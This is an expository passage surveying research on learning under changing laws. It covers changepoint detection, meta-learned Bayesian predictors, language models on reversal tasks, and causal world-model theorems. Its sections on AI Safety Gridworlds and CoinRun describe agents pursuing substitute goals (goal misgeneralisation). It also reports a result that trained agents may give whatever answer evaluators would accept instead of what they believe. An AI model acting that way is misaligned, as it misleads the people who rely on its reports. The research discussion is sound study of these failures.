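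These figures also explain the 0.50 in the table. With h = 0.01, switches occur about every 100 steps, and pairs of failures occur by chance about every 110. Two failures after a long run of successes are therefore about as likely to be chance as a switch. If switches occurred only once in 10,000 steps, the two-failure rule would raise about 90 false alarms per switch.

The trade-off disappears when there is no noise. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a game in which one option is always rewarded and the other never is. The two switch periodically, so a single missing reward proves that they have switched. Humans changed their choice after 96 per cent of unrewarded trials and macaques after 71 per cent.

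### Why training on many sources leads to Bayes-like prediction

The worked example gave the learner both laws in advance. When the new law is unknown as well, the learner can track the run length, which is the number of steps since the last switch. Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) assigns a probability to every possible run length. At each step a run either grows by one or drops to zero, and a hazard function gives the probability of a drop for each length. A constant hazard makes the process memoryless, so the probability of a switch at the next step doesn't depend on how long the current law has held.

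Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, asked whether neural networks could learn this kind of inference from training, without having Bayes' rule programmed into them. They used meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Each round of training draws a new source, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its log loss (the logarithmic penalty from the prediction games) in predicting each next symbol. The weights are frozen during testing, so the network can adapt only through its internal state, which changes as it reads the sequence.

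Counting sequences shows why this procedure favours Bayesian predictions. If the training set has 1,000 sequences from law A and 1,000 from law B, with no switches, about 100 of the A sequences and 900 of the B sequences begin with a failure. Among these 1,000 sequences, the second symbol is a success about 90 times under A and 90 times under B. A network that has read one failure could be reading any of them, so the forecast with the lowest average log loss is their overall success rate, 0.18. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast, because one failure raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes the probability of a success 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The match holds for every history, because each source supplies sequences with that history in proportion to its prior times its likelihood, where the network's prior is how often each kind of source appeared in training.

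For a general statement, write ξ for the mixture of all the training sources, each weighted by its frequency, and ρ for any predictor. Then

expected log loss of ρ − expected log loss of ξ = D(ξ ‖ ρ) ≥ 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals zero only when ρ and ξ are the same, so the Bayesian mixture is the unique best predictor on average. But the theorem does not guarantee that any setting of the network's weights can express the mixture, or that training will find such a setting. The network also needs memory. A predictor that ignores earlier symbols cannot match the mixture, however large it is, because the posterior weights depend on those symbols.

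### How close the networks came

Genewein and colleagues generated sequences of 256 zeros and ones. Each sequence was piecewise stationary, meaning that it was split into segments and the probability of a 1 stayed fixed within each segment. The network received only the symbols, with no markers between segments. The team chose coin-like sources because exact Bayesian algorithms exist for some patterns of switching, so they could check whether a network predicted as well as possible.

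All the comparison algorithms use the KT estimator, a close relative of Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability (number of 1s + ½)/(n + 1) after n symbols. The KT Oracle is given the true switching points and restarts its count at each one. Partition Tree Weighting, or PTW, has to infer them. It assumes that a fair coin decides whether the sequence has a switch exactly halfway, that if it does, another coin decides the same for each half, and so on. LIN averages over every possible way to cut the sequence into segments. Its hazard rate, the probability that a segment ends, falls from 1/20 after ten steps to 1/200 after a hundred. PTW and LIN are each optimal when switches follow their own assumptions.

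The researchers trained plain recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one symbol to the next, and LSTMs, recurrent networks with cells designed to hold information for longer. They also trained versions of both with an extra memory, and transformers, which can consult the whole sequence so far. They trained each type from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 new sequences. Regret here was the model's log loss minus that of a predictor that knew every switch and every probability, a stricter standard than the best fixed forecaster in a prediction game.

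The best networks of every type came close to the optimum on the kind of switching they had trained on, except that the plain recurrent network did slightly worse on PTW's pattern. On LIN's pattern, all the networks matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly from every starting point. When switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned the interval and performed as well as the KT Oracle without being given the switch times.

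Networks trained on PTW's or LIN's switching pattern did less well when tested on segments of random, uniformly distributed length. The LIN-trained networks did about as well as LIN, whose assumptions did not fit these segments either. The PTW-trained networks did slightly better than PTW, but those that had imitated PTW most closely in training seemed to do worst. They had learned a particular switching pattern that the test segments did not follow.

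Longer sequences caused a similar problem. Accuracy declined gradually as the length rose from 256 to 4,096, and the LSTMs' accuracy declined least. In sequences of 256 steps under PTW's pattern, a switch is most likely at step 128. The researchers gave one trained LSTM a sequence of 512 steps that contained no switch, and most of its extra loss relative to PTW came around steps 128 and 384. The LSTM had learned when switches were likely and applied that timing to a sequence where it no longer held.

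This early study used small networks and sources that produced only zeros and ones. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to transformers that predict a number from a list of inputs. During training, the rule connecting inputs to outputs changed once in each series of 30 examples, at a random point between the 10th and the 20th. In testing, the change always came at the 12th example, and the transformers closely matched a Bayesian predictor that averages over all the possible change points. Before the change, transformers that were not told when it would come predicted less accurately than one that was, because they were already allowing for a switch.

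Dudley and colleagues also trained transformers on worlds in which the second rule was roughly the reverse of the first. With the date of the change available, a transformer used the old examples to predict the new ones and matched a statistical method built for that purpose. Observations made under an old rule can stay useful after a switch if the learner knows how the two rules are related, which the transformer could learn here from earlier switches.

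### Language models and unannounced reversals

General-purpose language models are not specially trained on switching coins, but they have read documents that change topic without warning. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, 1,000 random numbers centred on 300, followed without notice by numbers centred on 700. They compared its predictions with those of a Bayesian observer that assumes all the numbers come from one unchanging source (equivalent to h = 0). A hundred numbers after the switch, that observer would still expect an average of about 336. The model's average prediction moved to 700 much faster, and its predictions spread out widely before narrowing again. When the source switched back and forth nine times, the model adjusted faster to the later switches than to the first, which the authors treat as early evidence that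 it was learning how the source changed.

Choosing actions seems to be harder. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three language models choose between two planets, where each visit won or lost 100 coins. The chances of winning on the two planets were 0.8 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5 and 0.5. These odds changed once at least seven of a model's last ten choices matched a target, normally the better planet, or after 16 trials if that had not happened. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the better planet might change several times, but not when. In the fixed schedule the three pairs of odds came in a set order, and in the random schedule each new pair was chosen at random from the other two. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials under each schedule.

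| Player | Schedule | Share of losses followed by a change of planet | Trials spent on the old planet after a switch | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.04 | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.04 | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.21 | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.21 | 10.9 | 131 |
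| Humans | Reference data | 0.50 | 2.9 | 137 |

Choosing a planet by tossing a coin would win half the time under any of the odds, or about 125 times in a game. DeepSeek-V3.2 won less often than that under both schedules, and GPT-5.2 did so under the fixed one. Players who switch late can do worse than chance because the odds change soon after they find the better planet, but if they stay on the worse one, they spend the full 16 trials there.

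A low rate of changing after losses can be reasonable. An ideal learner that knew the 0.8 and 0.2 odds and expected a reversal about every ten trials would stay after one loss following a winning run and leave after a second. After a full reversal, a learner following this rule leaves the old planet in 2.8 trials on average. The human average is close to this, though the human data are not separated by the two schedules. The language models took far longer to leave.

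Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning model to the choices and found different causes behind similar behaviour. Under the fixed schedule, DeepSeek-V3.2's estimated learning rate was 0.42 for gains and 0.03 for losses. Gemini-3-Flash learned about equally from both, but a small difference in estimated value made it choose one planet almost every time. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues' *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* had already found that language models learn more from outcomes that are better than expected than from those that are worse. It found similar patterns in idealised agents trained by meta-learning, so some asymmetry may be reasonable in certain tasks.

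The authors also conclude that unpredictability made the models more rigid, since they stayed longer on the old planet under the random schedule. The measure may exaggerate this. It defines the "old" planet as the one that was better in the previous period with unequal odds. Under the fixed schedule, the better planet always alternates between such periods. Under the random schedule, the same planet is better again about a quarter of the time, and staying on it then counts as persistence even though it is correct. This would also help explain why the models won more often under the random schedule while appearing more rigid.

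The prompt's demand for a one-letter answer with no explanation may also matter. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) compares language models with people on choice problems whose rewards change over time. Basic models accumulated regret much faster than people. Letting models reason before answering brought them close to human performance in some settings, but they still explored less effectively than people when rewards changed.

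Other reversal tasks have given mixed results. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that people and language models both scored almost zero on the first trial after an unannounced switch. In some sessions they reversed their responses throughout the task after that single error, and in others they recovered gradually. The researchers sorted sessions by accuracy on the trial right after the error, so the fast group's immediate recovery partly reflects this selection. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, on a task with one reversal, at trial 50. Although its training data included a task with several reversals, Centaur adapted weakly on average and in some runs did not adapt at all.

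### Learning how often the world changes

The ideal learner must be given either a value for h or a way to learn it. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) tunes h on a small sample of the data. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses a method that estimates h along with everything else, assuming that switches occur independently with the same unknown probability at each step. If the learner could see the switches and began with a uniform prior over h, its estimate would again follow Laplace's rule. After 100 switches in 10,000 steps, the estimated probability of a switch at the next step would be 101/10,002, or about 0.01.

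Such a learner allows the law to change but assumes that the rate of change will stay the same. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure* (2019) lists a fixed hazard function among the main assumptions of the Adams and MacKay method and warns that unsuitable settings make its predictions worse. A more cautious learner could let h switch occasionally, but it would then need a hazard rate for those switches, and a prior over that rate to learn it. Adding levels moves the assumption of uniformity to a higher level without removing it. A trained network gets all the levels together from its training sequences, without anyone specifying them. The guarantee of good average performance applies only to new sequences from the same distribution, a condition that Valiant's theorem also needed.

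Goodman's riddle also arises at the higher level, for hypotheses about when a law will switch. Suppose a law has held for 1,000 steps and the observations leave no doubt that it has not yet switched. A learner with a constant hazard rate of 0.01 gives a switch at the next step a probability of 0.01. LIN gives it 1/2,000, on the principle that a law that has lasted will probably continue. A third learner, convinced that switches come every 1,000 steps, gives it a probability of 1. The unbroken record had a probability of 1 under the third learner's hypothesis, about 0.018 under LIN's and about 0.00004 under the constant rate. The past evidence therefore favours the hypothesis that the law is about to end over both of the others, and only a low prior for that exact interval can count against it.

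Still, allowing for change adds little log loss when the world turns out to be stable. Genewein and colleagues show that when predictors start with unequal weights, the ln m limit on a Bayesian averager's extra log loss becomes log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the predictor it is compared with. PTW gives half its weight to the hypothesis of no switch, so in a world that never changes it loses at most one bit more over the whole sequence than a KT estimator that assumes stability from the start. In the two-law example, a learner with h = 0.01 loses at most about 14.5 bits more over 1,000 steps than one with h = 0. But if 1,000 failures follow 1,000 successes, the learner with h = 0 loses about 3,170 bits more during the failures than one that predicts with law B.

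Like the averager's bounds in the prediction games, these bounds hold for every sequence, so they give a reason to allow for change that does not depend on the future resembling the past. They do not settle which kinds of change to allow for. The bound for a switching pattern depends on the weight the learner gave that pattern beforehand, and a pattern with no weight has no bound.

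## Game-playing agents tested in altered levels

Networks that predict switching coins can see many switches during training, but game-playing agents have often trained without comparable changes. In two experiments, published in 2017 and 2021, researchers trained agents in levels that all shared some feature, then altered that feature and tested the agents without further training. The agents were tiny by current standards, and researchers have since found better ways to prevent the failures seen in these tests. But the experiments are simple enough to show exactly what the training did not determine.

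### A bridge moved by one cell

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues designed a set of worlds for testing the safety of learning agents. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. In the lava world, the agent has to use a bridge to get past a lake of lava. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on a single map, and on the test map the bridge is one cell higher or lower.

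The team tested two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learns only from actions chosen by its current policy, while Rainbow can also learn from stored experience of earlier policies. The researchers trained each for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. An agent that crosses safely in fewer than 50 steps finishes with a positive score. On the altered map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, losing 100 points.

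The agents could see where the lava was, because their input at each step included a number for every cell of the grid. In training, however, the numbers for the lava cells never changed. A policy that used only the agent's own position could therefore earn as much reward as one that also checked for lava, so the reward did not favour learning to check.

Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training map. Had the agents trained on many variants, the test map would have been just another variant and required little generalisation. The team suggests that an agent could pass the test either by sensing the lava and steering around it, or by following the path that stays farthest from the lava on the training map, as a precaution. The second solution needs a source of caution other than the reward, because extra steps lower the score and bring no benefit on the training map.

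### A coin that was always at the end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents can play levels they have not seen. A program generates as many levels as the experimenter wants. The character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The lava agents,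 by contrast, no longer did anything sensible.

A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A character running to the right will hit many coins on the way, so the agent may have collected many of them without seeking them. A baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, and the replication suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come merely from its skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues calculated their own baseline by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

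Distinguishing an agent that has the wrong goal from one that is just malfunctioning requires a test of whether it has a goal. Langosco and colleagues calculate the average probability of an agent's path if it came from an agent seeking some goal, and if it came from a "device" that responds to whatever is in front of it by a fixed rule. By their definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is higher. In a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced paths leading directly to the goal's old position. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is intractable in large worlds, so the diagnosis in CoinRun rests on watching what the agent does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify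 how low the reward has to be.

### Two goals with the same reward

In the training levels, the coin always stood next to the end wall, and reaching it ended the episode. An agent trying to reach the coin would therefore have succeeded in the same episodes, and earned the same reward, as an agent trying to reach the end. Reward was the only signal for which behaviour to strengthen, and it could not favour either goal. Similarly, the emeralds examined so far fit both of Goodman's hypotheses, that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue, equally well.

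The agent's inductive bias determined which goal it learned. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, either because it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent rewards. "Go right" is a plausible example because an agent can do it without recognising a coin.

The CoinRun agent's training was consistent with more than two goals. The agent consists of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently learned to value the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic gave its highest estimate to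 the spot just before the wall. Throughout training, the designers' goal of reaching the coin had coincided with the critic's goal of reaching the wall and the actor's goal of going right.

A maze experiment by the same team comes even closer to Goodman's question of which predicates to project. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 trials they counted. The agent had projected colour rather than shape, although its training was consistent with either.

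A CoinRun designer who suspects that the coin might move later can move it during training, whereas Goodman's observers cannot examine an emerald from after time t in advance. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved, and that more variation helped further. The 2 per cent change made only a small difference to the reward for running to the end rather than seeking the coin. If an agent that always runs to the end collects a randomly placed coin 55.5 per cent of the time, as in the replication, it would still earn 99.1 per cent of a perfect coin-seeker's reward in these training levels.

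A small difference in reward is not always enough to stop an agent from relying on a substitute for its intended goal. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner. They then trained further agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, enlarging the region each time. The corner was now an imperfect guide to the cheese, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

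Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, similarly varied the coin's position. When the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. This success was still an induction, because the goal "collect the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise run to the end" would have earned the same reward in training. The network's bias happened to favour the goal the designers intended.

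### Choosing the levels that tell goals apart

More recent work searches for informative levels automatically. The usual method, domain randomisation, draws training levels from a fixed distribution, so rare kinds of level stay rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that add an adversary, a program that selects levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its reward falls far short of the best possible. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore selects more levels with the cheese elsewhere, and always running to the corner no longer earns high reward in training.

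In the game Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1 per cent of the available levels could distinguish that goal from running to the corner. Domain randomisation still led to the wrong goal at that rate. The regret-based approach worked in most of the cases tested, but one way of estimating regret failed to favour the informative levels in a game about keys and chests. The approach also depends on which levels the generator can produce. If it never puts the cheese outside the corner, an agent that runs to the corner incurs no regret, so the adversary cannot find a level that exposes the wrong goal.

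*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether people can predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar levels from how it was trained. This question is still fairly new for agents trained in several stages, each with its own goal. The paper examines agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 environments unlike those in training. The larger scale matters because a single example like CoinRun shows that a network can learn the wrong goal, but not how often this happens or which goal a different procedure would produce.

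### The lever and the gate

Varied levels help most when designers can guess what will change. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can cope with a very wide range of changes must have learned a causal model of its world, which specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly.

Suppose a simulated world contains a lever, which is up or down, and a gate, which is open or shut. Over a long record, each is in either position half the time. In 90 per cent of the steps they match, meaning that the gate is open when the lever is down and shut when the lever is up. Two different worlds could produce this record. In one, a fair coin sets the lever, which then moves the gate to the matching position with probability 0.9. In the other, the coin sets the gate, which moves the lever to match with the same probability. Every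 possible record is equally probable in both worlds, so the data can never favour one over the other.

An agent sees the lever and bets on whether the gate is open or shut. A correct bet on "open" pays 1 point, a correct bet on "shut" pays 2, and a wrong bet pays nothing. When the lever is down, the expected payoff is 0.9 for "open" and 0.2 for "shut". When the lever is up, "shut" is the better bet. The best policy is therefore the same in both worlds, as long as nobody interferes.

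Now somebody pushes the lever down by hand and tells the agent so. Write x for the lever's position and y for the gate's. The probability of any combination is a product of two factors, one for each mechanism:

Lever works the gate: P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Gate moves the lever: P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Intervening on the lever removes the lever's factor and leaves the gate's factor unchanged. In the first world, the remaining factor is P(y | x), so the gate is open with probability 0.9. In the second world, it is P(y), so the gate is open with probability 0.5 regardless of the lever's position.

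| After somebody pushes the lever down | Lever works the gate | Gate moves the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the gate is open | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected payoff from betting "open" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected payoff from betting "shut" | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Best bet | Open | Shut |

An agent that knows only the record cannot tell which column applies. Compared with the best bet in each world, it loses an average of 0.5 points if it bets "open" in the second world and 0.7 if it bets "shut" in the first. Betting "open" with probability 7/12 limits the expected loss to about 0.29 in either world, and no policy that is the same in both worlds can do better in both. An agent that does better in both must therefore behave differently in each, so it must have some information about which way the causation runs.

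### The causal model theorem

Richens and Everitt generalise this reasoning with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. Some nodes represent features of the world, one represents the agent's decision, and one represents the utility, or payoff. An arrow from a feature to the decision means that the agent can observe that feature before it chooses. Each feature has a table of probabilities for its values, given its direct causes.

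The changes in the theorem are local interventions, each of which applies a function to the value of one variable, regardless of the values of the others. The function might fix the value, shift it by a constant or reverse it. Moving an object in a game is a shift of this kind, so the moved coin in CoinRun would count. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with mixtures, in which one of several interventions is chosen at random with known probabilities. The theorem is stated for local interventions because an experimenter can apply them without already knowing the causal graph.

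For each intervention σ, the agent has a policy, and its regret must never exceed some limit δ:

expected utility of the agent's policy under σ ≥ expected utility of the best policy under σ − δ

Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the features of the world. If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the whole causal graph and all its probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. If δ is small but positive, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, though some weak causal links may be missing. Another theorem shows the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to find policies with low regret.

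To keep the problem manageable, the theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the features that determine its payoff, and that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the world. It also holds only for "almost all" diagrams. The exceptions are finely tuned worlds, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of payoffs but never their average, so no choice depends on that variable.

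### Reading the model from the agent's choices

Richens and Everitt prove the theorem by describing how an observer could recover the causal model from the agent's choices alone. The observer knows the payoffs and can ask what the agent would do under any announced intervention. The observer looks for the point at which the agent's choice changes.

Suppose the agent knows the lever works the gate. If it is told that somebody has pushed the lever down, it bets "open". The observer then announces a gamble. With probability q, somebody only pushes the lever down. Otherwise, they also force the gate shut. The agent bets "open" when q is 1 and "shut" when q is 0, so it must switch at some value in between.

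Let p be the unknown probability that the gate is open after somebody pushes the lever down. In the gamble, the gate is open with probability qp. Betting "open" is therefore worth qp and betting "shut" is worth 2(1 − qp). These are equal when

qp = 2/3

The observer varies q and finds that the agent switches at about 0.74, so p is 0.9. The observer then repeats this with the lever pushed up. The agent now bets "shut" when nobody touches the gate, so the alternative in the gamble has to force the gate open. This time the agent switches at about 0.37, and a similar equation gives a probability of 0.1 that the gate is open. The two probabilities differ, so the lever affects the gate.

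An agent that knows the gate moves the lever would bet "shut" in both cases and switch at two thirds in both. The observer would calculate a probability of 0.5 each time and conclude that the lever has no effect on the gate. The theorem assumes that no common cause is missing from the list of variables, so the gate must be moving the lever.

In larger diagrams, the method first finds the probabilities for the variables that directly affect the payoff, then uses them to work back through the causes of those variables. Richens and Everitt tested it on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with two hidden variables. They recovered causal models from the choices of simulated agents and measured how the errors depended on the regret the agents were allowed.

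The theorem shows that a robust agent's policies contain enough information for an observer to compute the causal model. This does not imply that a network stores the model in any recognisable form or reasons with a causal graph when it acts.

### What the theorem leaves open

The agent in the theorem knows which intervention has taken place, as if each CoinRun level began with a reliable notice of how the coin had been moved. This makes the result stronger in one way, because an agent that can cope without the notice could also cope with it by ignoring it, and so must have learned at least as much. But the theorem does not explain how an agent could work out what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses this problem with a planner that keeps a joint belief about the current state and which intervention produced its present world. The planner can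 use its observations to narrow down the change, but it still needs a causal model and a set of possible changes to start from.

The variables are also fixed in advance. Mixtures of interventions can produce any probability distribution over those variables, but they cannot add a variable or change the agent's intended goal. An intervention, by definition, leaves the mechanisms it does not act on unchanged. An agent that uses its knowledge of the gate after somebody has moved the lever assumes that the gate still works the same way. This is a limited form of the assumption that nature is uniform, applied to each mechanism separately.

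The original theorem excludes most games, including CoinRun, because a player's moves affect what happens next. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proving that agents which adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect their environment.

It is harder to explain how an agent could acquire the causal model. The theorem establishes that a robust agent must have one, but the lever and gate show that an agent may never be able to learn it from one unchanging world. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions. The agent needs further assumptions or evidence from a world that has changed, and even partial evidence can help. If somebody starts opening the gate more often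 and the lever is then down more often too, the gate must influence the lever, and an agent could learn this from readings of the lever alone.

A correct causal model can also speed up relearning after a change. If the lever works the gate and somebody changes how often the lever is down, only P(x), the distribution of lever positions, needs updating. A model in which the gate moves the lever can describe the same data, but it would have to revise both its factors. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) confirms that, for pairs of variables like this, the causal model adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause.

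The theorem does not solve CoinRun's problem of which goal an agent learns, because it takes the utility function as given. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use influence diagrams to study a version of that problem in which people train an agent to answer questions. The agent might learn to report what it believes, or to give whichever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators are always right during training, an agent with either goal gets a perfect score. Later, the two agents may answer differently on questions about facts the evaluators cannot observe, even if both have perfect causal knowledge of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about the agent's behaviour can guarantee an agent that reports what it believes, even if all the feedback is correct.

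### New goals in a fixed world

A theorem with a similar name, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns an agent whose goals change while its world stays the same. The world has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

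An observer can then use the agent's policy to estimate each transition probability, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose P is one half and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most about 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most about 0.024 if it can handle goals of 1,001 steps. At 1,001 steps, even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a model accurate to within about 0.07.

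The proof again depends on finding where an agent's choice changes. The observer offers goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and the agent's first action reveals which one it has chosen. For example, if pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate, the goal might be to pull it 100 times and have the gate open either at most 60 times or more than 60 times. By replacing 60 with other numbers and seeing where the agent's choice switches, the observer can estimate how often a pull opens the gate. The same paper proves that if an agent pursues only goals one step ahead, even a perfect policy puts no useful limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

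*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds that the agent can only partly see. The second extension has limits, because if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case nobody can recover them from it.

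Neither version of this result covers a change in the laws. A table of transition probabilities lists what each action does in each state, but not which entries would change together if somebody moved a bridge or reversed a mechanism. The causal theorem concerns that information. The lamp that turns blue after 1,000 steps falls outside the 2025 theorem however one describes it. If the state is only the lamp's colour, the transition probabilities change at step 1,001, which the theorem rules out. Adding a step counter to the state keeps the probabilities constant, but the agent can then never return to an earlier step, and the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other.

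## Models trained on simulated orbits and collisions

An agent's choices can reveal its model of the world, but a network that only predicts a planet's path or the continuation of a video of moving balls takes no actions and receives no reward. To find out whether such a network has learned the law behind its data, researchers have to test it on tasks or conditions that its training did not cover. The law stays the same in these experiments, so a network that had learned it could in principle handle the new cases.

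### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The transformer learned to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

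Such accuracy does not show that the network uses a law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century without a law of force. For one planet and one sun, Isaac Newton's law of gravitation yields the same ellipses, so both accounts fit the record. Newton's law can also be used to calculate other quantities, such as the sun's pull on the planet at each moment.

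Vafa and colleagues therefore devised an inductive bias probe, a test of how a network generalises from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next. The researchers define a quantity as a randomly weighted sum of the state's components and record its value at 100 points from different orbits. They train a copy of the network a little further on those 100 examples, then have it predict the quantity for other orbits. They repeat this with 100 such datasets, starting from a fresh copy each time. They then measure how similar the copies' predictions are for pairs of points, and compare the results with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. If the network generalises by state, it should make similar predictions for two points whenever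 the oracle does.

The transformer failed this test. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

The team also trained the network to predict forces. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest poorly. The team then trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Searches on five samples of the network's predictions returned five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. Searches on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law every time.

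Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their appendix supports a weaker conclusion. All five samples were random draws from one network's predictions on one test set, so the changing formulas may only mean that no short formula in the masses and the distance fits those predictions well. The network could still follow one consistent rule based on other quantities.

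The team's checks largely answer another possible objection, that a planet's own mass barely affects its path, so the network could hardly infer the mass, and therefore the force, from positions alone. In the symbolic regression experiment, the training data included two true forces from every test system, which left only the distance to account for. The team also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, each of which visibly moves the other. The transformer still failed, and symbolic regression returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

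Training on text that describes Newton's law may not be enough for a model to apply it either. In a small test, the team gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' force predictions for the remaining points were poor.

### An ellipse or a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how Vafa's team encoded positions. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated, random initial code. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly. Without accurate positions it could not compute distances, or a force that depends on them.

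Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise in training so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They then looked for physical quantities in the networks' internal activity with linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of that activity. A perfect estimate scores 1. When a transformer received 100 past positions, the probes scored about 0.998 for the measurements of the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. When it received only two, they scored about 0.9 for the ellipse and about 0.999 for the force.

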